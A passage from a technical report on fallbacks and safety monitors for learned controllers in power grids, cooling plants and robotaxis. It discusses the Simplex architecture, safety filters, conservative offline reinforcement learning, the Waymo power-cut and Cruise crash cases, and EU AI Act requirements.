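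This is some of the clearest evidence from grid research that a policy's own commands do harm in unfamiliar states. But agents that had trained at 80 percent also did poorly at that threshold, surviving 45 percent of the month, so unfamiliarity was not the only cause. Van der Sar and colleagues do not report the agents' confidence.

On this grid, overloads were almost as rare at the higher thresholds. The agents trained and tested at 99 percent had overloaded lines in 0.009 percent of steps, compared with 0.008 percent for those at 95 percent. Van der Sar and colleagues expect performance to fall if the threshold goes above 100 percent, because the agent may then act too late to save the line.

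When an opponent attacked lines, agents trained under attack still did best with the 99 percent threshold, but they survived only 7 percent of the month, about two days, compared with 2 percent for the do-nothing agent. No agent completed a month. An activity threshold prevents needless commands on calm days but leaves the policy in full control during an emergency, when conditions are most dangerous and often least familiar.

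### Returning to the original layout

Switching actions leave lasting changes, so a policy that resolves one overload after another can gradually take the grid far from its reference topology, in which all the equipment at each substation connects to the same busbar. The runner-up in the 2021 trust contest did this. Many contest agents undo their changes when the lines are safely below their limits, because their designers assume that a grid is most stable in its reference topology.

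In the experiments by Marchesini and colleagues, the idle rule did better than the recovery rule on the smallest grid with all three algorithms, but the recovery rule did better every time on the larger grids. This may be because a larger grid gives the policy more ways to move away from the normal layout.

Van der Sar and colleagues found that reverting to the reference topology raised PPO's survival on the 14-substation grid from 87 to 94 percent at best. Unlike the activity threshold, this rule had almost no effect when added to agents that had trained without it. When the researchers removed the rule from agents that had trained with it, survival fell to between 59 and 73 percent, probably because these agents had had little practice with a grid that stayed in an altered layout. Switching off the rule in a real control room, for example during a software update, would therefore cause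 a distribution shift for the policy.

Reverting too eagerly can make the grid alternate between two layouts. To prevent this, the agent that won the 2022 contest sets a minimum time between reversions. Another agent reverts only between 3 and 6 a.m., when the grid tends to be more stable. Reverting added little switching in the PPO tests, where trained agents reverted at most about four times a month.

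### The Simplex architecture

In an emergency, an engineer needs some way to overrule the policy's bad commands. Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, described an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one whose behaviour engineers can verify. They first work out the simple controller's recoverable set. The system then repeats these steps:

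1. The complex controller, which here is the learned policy, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where that command could take the plant by the next decision, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors.
3. If all the predicted states are in the recoverable set, the command goes to the plant.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. The policy regains control when the plant is well inside the set again.

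A safety filter applies a similar test to each command but may replace only the unsafe command, often with the closest one that passes. Aerospace engineers call this family of designs run-time assurance.

Such a system stays safe however bad the policy is, provided the plant starts in the recoverable set. If the monitor accepts the policy's command, it has checked that the next state is also in the set. If it rejects the command, the simple controller keeps the plant in the set by definition. The same reasoning applies at every later decision.

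In the unstable plant from earlier, for example, a deviation *x* grows by a fifth at each step, and a command can change it by up to *U* in either direction. The simple controller pushes back with full force, so a large deviation *x* becomes 1.2*x* − *U*. This is no larger than *x* if *x* is at most 5*U*, so the recoverable set contains all deviations up to 5*U*.

If the deviation is 3*U* and the policy pushes the wrong way with full force, the deviation grows to 4.6*U*. The monitor allows this push because 4.6*U* is inside the set. A second wrong push would take the deviation to 6.52*U*, so the simple controller takes over and brings it to 4.52*U* instead. The monitor works without measuring the policy's confidence or how familiar the state is. But it allowed the first harmful push because it checks only whether the plant can still recover.

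The guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. If deviations actually grow by a quarter at each step, the recoverable set extends only to 4*U*. The first wrong push then takes the plant to 4.75*U*, and even full force in the right direction can't bring it back. An error of 4 percent in the growth factor was enough to make the monitor fail. An engineer could allow for this by using the 4*U* limit from the start, but the monitor would then hand over to the simpler controller more often.

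Before adding a policy to such a system, an engineer should check how well the fallback performs alone. Van der Sar and colleagues tested a greedy agent that simulates every permitted switching action and picks the one that results in the lowest maximum line load. On the 14-substation grid without attacks, this agent completed every month, while each of their learned agents completed fewer on average.

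The greedy agent's disadvantage was speed. It took about 370 milliseconds to choose among 133 actions, compared with 2 milliseconds for PPO. At the same rate per action, choosing among the roughly 65,000 actions on the 36-substation grid would take three minutes of each five-minute step. Each action would probably take longer to simulate on the larger grid.

When the opponent attacked lines, the greedy agent survived only 9 percent of the month. A fallback that works perfectly in ordinary conditions can therefore recover from far fewer states in difficult ones, so engineers need to calculate its recoverable set for the conditions in which they expect the policy to fail.

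### How late is too late

A fallback also needs time to work. Suppose a line is 25 MW over its limit and will disconnect if the overload lasts more than 15 minutes. The fallback can remove 10 MW in each five-minute step, but the excess stays at 25 MW while the policy is in control.

| Time | Fallback takes over at once | Fallback takes over one step late |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 MW over | 25 MW over |
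| 5 minutes | 15 MW over | 25 MW over |
| 10 minutes | 5 MW over | 15 MW over |
| 15 minutes | Within limit | 5 MW over |

The fallback clears the overload just in time if it takes over at once, but if it starts one step late, the line is still overloaded after 15 minutes and disconnects.

The recoverable set here depends on both the size of the overload and how long it has lasted. The fallback can clear up to 30 MW if it starts immediately, 20 MW after five minutes and 10 MW after ten. At the start, the monitor should therefore accept any command that cuts the excess to 20 MW or less within five minutes. A command that removes only 5 MW passes this test even though the line stays overloaded, while doing nothing fails it.

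A trigger that waits for three alarms in a row causes a ten-minute delay, after which the excess would have to be no more than 10 MW. In the tests by van der Sar and colleagues, however, a line that reached twice its limit disconnected immediately, so a filter could help only by rejecting the command beforehand.

### Filters that look one step ahead

Computing a recoverable set for a whole transmission grid is difficult, so some researchers use a simpler check that simulates each command one step ahead. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a filter that rejects a command if the simulator predicts that any line will exceed its limit. The full system combines this filter with a hierarchical controller, in which a learned policy chooses from a short list of switching actions and a lower layer checks them.

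In the main test, Malik forced a line out of service on the 14-substation grid and averaged the results over 20 runs. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours.

| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Commands rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without filter | 50 | 121% | – |
| Policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical controller with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

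The policy lasted about three times as long with the filter, which is good evidence that some of the commands it blocked were harmful. The filter accounts for much less of the hierarchical controller's success, because it rejected only one command in every four runs. Malik does not report how the hierarchical controller performed without the filter after an outage, so we can't tell how much each part contributed.

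Malik describes the line limits as hard constraints, but the ordinary policy's peak loading still averaged 114 percent with the filter. A one-step filter can't prevent an overload that an outage or rising demand has already caused, and it may stop the controller from fixing one. In the timing example, no command can clear a 25 MW overload in five minutes, so a filter that rejects every command predicted to leave a line overloaded would reject the fallback's 10 MW correction. If the filter then replaced that command with the do-nothing action, the line would stay 25 MW over until it disconnected.

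It's unclear which action Malik's filter substitutes, because the preprint describes a search for the closest safe action in one place and a switch to doing nothing in another. It also gives the loading limit as both 100 percent and 98 percent. The preprint has a single author and still contains a note about replacing its figures, so its numbers are weaker evidence than those from the benchmark studies.

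A second test used a larger grid that the controllers had not trained on. All four versions survived the full 200 steps, including the policy with neither the filter nor the hierarchy, so the test gives no evidence that either one improves survival on an unfamiliar grid. The filter did reduce the hierarchical controller's peak loading from 98 to 87 percent, but the policy with neither component averaged 88 percent.

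Malik did not test a do-nothing controller, but on the same 14-substation grid, the do-nothing agent of van der Sar and colleagues lasted about 1,700 steps on average. It would probably survive most 200-step runs under ordinary conditions. In those conditions, Malik's policy averaged 164 steps without the filter and 188 with it, which suggests that the policy was worse than doing nothing and that the filter removed only part of the harm. However, the two studies may have started their runs at different points. Random commands with a filter lasted only 102 steps, so the filter is no substitute for a good policy.

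Any one-step filter also needs an accurate simulator. If the simulator underestimates a line's load by 3 percent, a command predicted to load the line to 99 percent of its limit will overload it. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would require a fast and reliable approximation. Changes in the plant are a particular danger. If damage to a transformer changes how power flows, the filter's model may be as outdated as the policy's training data. Comparing each prediction with the measurements that follow, as with the transition detector described earlier, can at least reveal such a change.

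### Caution built in by training

Training a policy to avoid overloads does not reliably prevent them. Marchesini and colleagues trained a version of PPO with penalties that grew for as long as the policy broke a safety limit. Even on the smallest grid, this version survived poorly and overloaded lines more severely than the versions without the penalties. They suspect the added constraints made the task too hard to learn.

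Pessimistic methods instead counter the tendency of offline reinforcement learning to overrate untried actions, by lowering the estimated value of actions missing from the record. A widely used one is conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020. It adds a term to the training loss for each recorded state *s* and action *a*:

log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

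The sum covers every available action *a*′, so the first part is close to the highest estimated value in that state. Suppose the recorded action has an estimated value of 10 and an untried one has 14. The term is then about 4.02, and training reduces it by lowering the value of the untried action and raising that of the recorded action. The ordinary learning target limits how far both values can move.

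The penalty can make the policy miss improvements. If the untried action really was worth 14, the policy gives up 4 each time it chooses the recorded one. A stronger penalty protects better against overestimated values but keeps the policy closer to past practice. The engineer has to choose the penalty's strength without testing the untried actions on the plant.

Conservative Q-learning directly lowers the value estimates of untried actions only in recorded states. In a state unlike any of these, training has not directly lowered any of the estimates, and the policy still picks the action with the highest one. The method therefore protects better against untried actions than against unfamiliar conditions.

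*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) deals with sparse data more directly. Its method, SPIBB, starts with a baseline policy, such as the controller already running the plant, and counts how often each action occurs in each recorded state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It assigns the remaining probability to the best of the well-tested actions.

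For example, suppose that in a certain state the baseline charges a battery 60 percent of the time, leaves it alone 38 percent and discharges it 2 percent. In 500 visits to that state, these actions occurred 300, 190 and 10 times. With a threshold of 50 occurrences, SPIBB keeps the 2 percent chance of discharging and gives the other 98 percent to charging or leaving the battery alone, whichever has the higher estimated value. In a state with no records, it copies the baseline entirely.

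A new policy trained this way is unlikely to be much worse than the baseline if conditions match the records. But it can't improve on the baseline where data are scarce, so it keeps the baseline's mistakes there. If discharging is dangerous in this state, the new policy still does it 2 percent of the time.

Counting also works only if states repeat. A grid with a thousand readings almost never returns to exactly the same state, so engineers have to estimate how many similar states the records contain. That estimate requires a measure of similarity, which can fail in the same ways as the novelty scores described earlier.

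A third approach uses the tendency of some networks to revert to a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues chose rewards that make abstaining the constant answer: +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class is right a tenth of the time and earns −3.5 on average. On unfamiliar inputs, a network that learns to predict these rewards should therefore predict about −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and so abstain.

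With the same rewards, this design fails if any single command was right in more than 80 percent of the training cases, because that command then earned more on average than abstaining. Suppose a battery policy can charge, discharge or abstain, and charging was right in 90 percent of the training cases. Charging earned 0.5 on average, so a policy that reverts to its training averages will charge the battery in every unfamiliar state.

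Increasing the penalty for a wrong answer from 4 to 19 would raise this limit to 95 percent and make abstaining the constant answer again. But the policy would also abstain in familiar conditions whenever its chance of being right was below 95 percent, so the fallback would have to handle many more ordinary decisions.

In the image tests described earlier, this caution reduced reward only slightly on familiar images, though Kang and colleagues say their method is probably no better than the best existing ones.

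Abstaining always earned 0 in those tests. On a real plant its value depends on what the fallback can still do, so an engineer would have to set that reward separately for different states. For the line that is 25 MW over its limit, abstaining is a good choice at the start but too late five minutes later.

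## What deployed systems have done at their limits

Whether abstaining helps depends on what takes over from the controller, and field records from cooling plants and robotaxis show how much that can vary. Companies wrote or paid for most of these records, and the records contain far less data than the simulation studies.

### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 Google began using a learned system that advised data-centre staff on cooling. The staff found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort, so Google built a version that sends commands itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how this version's neural networks receive readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.

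The program estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks its chosen commands against safety limits the operators defined, and the data centre's local control system then checks them against its own limits. If the learned system breaks a limit anyway, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also exit AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its conventional rules. The transfer is gradual to prevent sudden changes in cooling.

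A wasteful setting could pass both checks if it stayed within their limits. Google also restricted the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some possible savings for safety. Even so, energy savings grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later.

Gamble and Gao report no failures, but they don't say how often the program discarded actions or how often operators took over. Their article is a company announcement, so the absence of reported failures is weak evidence that none occurred.

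### Cooling two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a later paper, discusses problems much more openly. It describes BCOOLER, which adapts the data-centre method to chillers in commercial buildings. In a three-month test at each of two sites, BCOOLER alternated daily with the building's conventional rules. It cut energy use by 9 percent at a university and 13 percent at a mixed-use building, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

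Every five minutes, the program considers up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy fixed limits on commands. For each combination, ten networks predict its energy use and its effect on measurements such as water temperature. The program adds the standard deviation of their predictions to the average and rejects the combination if the total exceeds a limit. With a limit of 45°F, for example, an average prediction of 44°F passes if the standard deviation is 0.5°F but fails if it is 2°F.

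When choosing among the remaining combinations, the program penalises disagreement between the networks in 95 percent of decisions. In the other 5 percent, it rewards disagreement so that the system can learn from less familiar combinations. Suppose combination A has a predicted power use of 500 kW with a standard deviation of 10 kW, and combination B has 490 kW with a standard deviation of 40 kW. Normally the program adds the standard deviation to the prediction, compares 510 with 530, and chooses A. When exploring, it subtracts the standard deviation, compares 490 with 450, and is more likely to choose B. The temperature check remains cautious in both cases.

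Control returns to the conventional rules if BCOOLER breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount, if it finds no acceptable command, or if the engineers dislike its recommendations. An operator must then flip a switch before BCOOLER can resume. This manual step prevents the rapid switching that can occur with an uncertainty threshold, but someone has to decide when the controller is fit to return.

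Luo and colleagues describe three kinds of problem:

- **Conflicting limits.** The building managers had never had to write down all their constraints in mathematical form. Some combinations left no permitted command, so BCOOLER produced none, even though its networks may have been confident about what would happen.
- **Bad measurements.** Some sensors stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. Automatic checks caught many of these errors, but engineers found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or after it had lost control of the plant.
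- **Networks that ignored the commands.** The conventional rules had nearly always used the same settings, so early networks learned to predict energy use from the state of the plant alone. Their predictions matched the historical data well, but they couldn't tell a good command from a bad one.

The third problem could also defeat the confidence check. If all ten networks ignore a setting, their predictions and their disagreement stay the same when that setting changes, so the program can't use either to detect a bad value. The engineers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what they knew about chillers. To fix it, they limited the networks' inputs and trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation.

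BCOOLER stayed within its temperature and flow limits about as often as the conventional rules did. Luo and colleagues don't report how often BCOOLER handed back control or how much its networks disagreed beforehand. They also excluded the two hours after each handover from the energy comparison, so the savings don't account for any extra energy used during the transition.

### Advising and acting within limits

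Google's first system only advised, while its successor and BCOOLER act within limits. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US and six other countries, lists established and potential uses of AI in industry. Most are advisory, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance or alerting operators to an anomaly.

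The list also includes local controllers that run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. It doesn't name individual grids or factories, so it can't be used to count the learned controllers that act without approval.

### Robotaxis stopped by a power cut

On 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis caused a traffic problem in San Francisco by responding cautiously to a power cut. Nearly a third of the city lost power, according to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that videos showed several of them stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

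Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo then suspended the service, directed its cars to park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

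An increase in requests can cause a long queue. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars normally send five. If a power cut raises this to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. If the cars sent only 15 requests a minute, there would be no lasting backlog.

The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, and Axios emphasises the danger of cars losing contact with remote staff. Waymo mentions the backlog but not a loss of contact. Either way, the outage caused the cars to send requests for help and also made help harder to get. An engineer testing one car on a normal day would have found that the fallback worked well.

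Waymo's cars failed by asking for confirmation when they could have driven on, which is the opposite of confident wrong action. Waymo introduced the confirmation procedure as a precaution early in its deployment, but doesn't say whether a learned component or a hand-written rule decided when a car should ask.

Waymo plans to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes a human check that might have prevented some mistakes. Weighing these effects requires knowing how often the remote staff's answers changed what a car did, and Waymo hasn't published that figure.

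### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise in San Francisco injured a pedestrian by moving after it had stopped. A human driver in the next lane had hit her first and knocked her into the robotaxi's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
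| −2.9 seconds | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 seconds | She enters the robotaxi's lane, when immediate braking would still avoid contact |
| −0.25 seconds | The robotaxi commands steering and braking |
| 0 seconds | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | It begins to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip triggers a mode that gradually stops the car |
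| 8.8 seconds | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet while moving to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stopped state. Koopman points out that this need not be the least risky state available. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before anyone could assess the situation.

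Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem determined whether the car pulled over or stayed still, based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The subsystem misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over.

There is good evidence that this command did harm. The car had already stopped, so it would not have dragged her if it had done nothing. Cruise's later software update would have kept the car stationary. Neither Cruise nor Koopman reports how confident the subsystem was in its diagnosis.

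The role of machine learning is less clear. Koopman reports that the car used it to predict the pedestrian's path. Earlier, the car had accelerated while she was crossing its lane because it predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. She did clear the lane, but then the other car hit her. Cruise doesn't say whether the collision subsystem was learned or hand-written, so the crash is evidence about automated fallbacks in general but can't be attributed to a learned policy.

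The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so a fail-stop computer would also have kept running. The car never recognised that someone was underneath it, but it ended the manoeuvre because its wheels were slipping. This wheel-slip check, like the transition detector described earlier, could respond only after the command had taken effect. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

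Waymo corrected its system to keep its cars moving at more intersections, while Cruise corrected its system to keep its cars still after a collision like this one. Neither moving nor stopping is safe in every situation, so a vehicle still has to identify its situation correctly to choose between them.

### When every unit hands over at once

Controllers that share a model may abstain together because the same conditions are unfamiliar to all of them. Suppose 40 controllers each control 25 MW of a grid's supply. If one stops, the grid loses only 25 MW, but if all of them stop, it loses 1,000 MW, which may be more than other power plants can replace at once.

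An average abstention rate does not show this danger. The table assumes that each controller abstains on 1 percent of its decisions and that the grid has 100 MW in reserve, enough to replace four controllers.

| | Controllers abstain independently | Controllers always abstain together |
|---|---|---|
| Average power lost | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| Chance that the loss exceeds the reserve | About 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 |
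| Loss in a shared event | – | 1,000 MW |

Testing one controller would reveal the 1 percent rate but not which column applies. To learn that, engineers need to test the whole fleet under the same storm, software update or false sensor feed. They could also use four different models, each in ten controllers, so that a weakness in one model removes only 250 MW. But four models trained on the same data might all abstain in the same storm.

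Correlation also changes the penalty that Chow's rule should assign to abstaining. When one controller abstains, the fallback may do almost no harm because the reserve replaces its 25 MW. If all 40 controllers assume that low penalty, each will abstain readily, and together they could cause a blackout. The penalty should therefore depend on how many other controllers are likely to abstain at the same time. Similarly, one robotaxi waiting for an answer delays a few drivers, but hundreds waiting at once can block routes that emergency vehicles need.

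### Reduced service instead of stopping

A fail-operational system continues to provide a reduced service after part of it fails. In the example, each controller could stop following its learned policy but hold its output at 25 MW while the operator replaces the controllers in stages. If other plants can add 100 MW every five minutes, the operator can replace four controllers at each step and finish in 50 minutes with no loss of supply.

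If all 40 controllers stopped at once, the shortage would start at 1,000 MW and fall by 100 MW every five minutes. Over 50 minutes, customers would go without about 458 MWh, even if the initial loss didn't cause a wider blackout. Waymo similarly returned its parked cars to their depots in waves.

Reduced service has risks of its own. A fixed output can overload a line as conditions change, and a battery can't hold 25 MW forever. Let *S* be the cost of stopping and *R* the ordinary cost of reduced service. If reduced service has a probability *q* of causing further harm that costs *H*, it is better than stopping when

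*R* + *qH* < *S*.

Suppose *S* is 1,000, *R* is 100 and *H* is 3,000 for the whole fleet. Reduced service is then better when *q* is below 0.3. If only one controller has a problem and the reserve can replace it, *S* is close to zero and stopping is usually better.

The reduced mode also must not depend on whatever failed. The walking robot in the PROOF study had been trained to walk without its camera. The Cruise car, however, pulled over based on its mistaken diagnosis of the collision, so the fallback repeated the original error. In a cooling plant, a stuck temperature sensor could give false readings to the conventional rules as well as the learned controller.

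Stopping is the better choice when the stopped state is stable, few units stop together, and a wrong movement could do irreversible harm. The Cruise car met these conditions after its first stop, but an unstable drone never meets them because it has no stable stopped state. A robotaxi stopped at a dark intersection may meet them when it is alone, but not when hundreds of others have stopped too.

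### What official guidance and law require

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment unless a person is in the loop. They recommend setting performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI control, and providing a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that an active AI system can cause problems that escalate before operators notice them. They also advise that operators almost certainly should not use language models to make safety decisions in industrial plants.

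The agencies want AI systems to fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations, which supports fail-operational design where stopping would cut off a service. They recommend that operators plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, keep staff practised in manual control, and compare how often false alarms and real problems occur. Their voluntary guidance lists cascading failure as a risk but doesn't explain how to stagger the handover when many controllers revert together.

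Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require systems classed as high-risk to perform consistently and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but doesn't prescribe a particular fallback. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but an operator could not tell from a single figure how the system behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

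Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to override its output and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For a drone in flight or a fleet supplying 1,000 MW, designers would first have to create a safe state, for example through a controlled landing or a staggered handover.

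These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI embedded in products.

### What case reports cannot show

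A case report can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. Waymo reports 7,000 successful crossings, but not how many confirmation requests its cars sent, how many cars blocked traffic or how long they waited. Without those figures, we can't calculate how often caution caused a delay or compare the cars with human drivers in the same conditions.

Rare failures also take a great deal of driving to measure. Cruise estimated that its subsystem could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 percent upper limit on that rate after a trial with no failures is about three divided by the length of the trial. Showing that such collisions occur less than once in 100 million miles would therefore take about 300 million miles without one. Waymo reported a total of more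 than 100 million autonomous miles when it published its account of the power cut.

The same calculation applies to cooling. BCOOLER controlled two buildings on alternate days for three months each, which gives about 90 days of control in total. Even if it had no serious failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be three in 90 days, or one a month. The tests also took place between the warmer and cooler seasons, so they provide little evidence about the hottest days of summer.

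Failures that nobody notices or reports are a separate problem. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road safety regulator's investigation of Cruise, lists one report made to the regulator's defects office and 2,759 that Cruise identified in its own data. Many of the 2,759 may have involved no failure, since they covered Cruise's general performance around pedestrians and after collisions. They included 1,113 conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. An outsider who counted only public complaints would have missed nearly all of these reports.

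Companies may also leave out facts they know. Koopman reports that Cruise did not volunteer that its car had dragged the pedestrian, although the remote staff seem to have known almost immediately. Companies may never learn of less dramatic failures. A cooling controller that wasted 2 percent of its energy on unusual days would not break a safety limit or trigger a handover, so its operators might never look for the cause.
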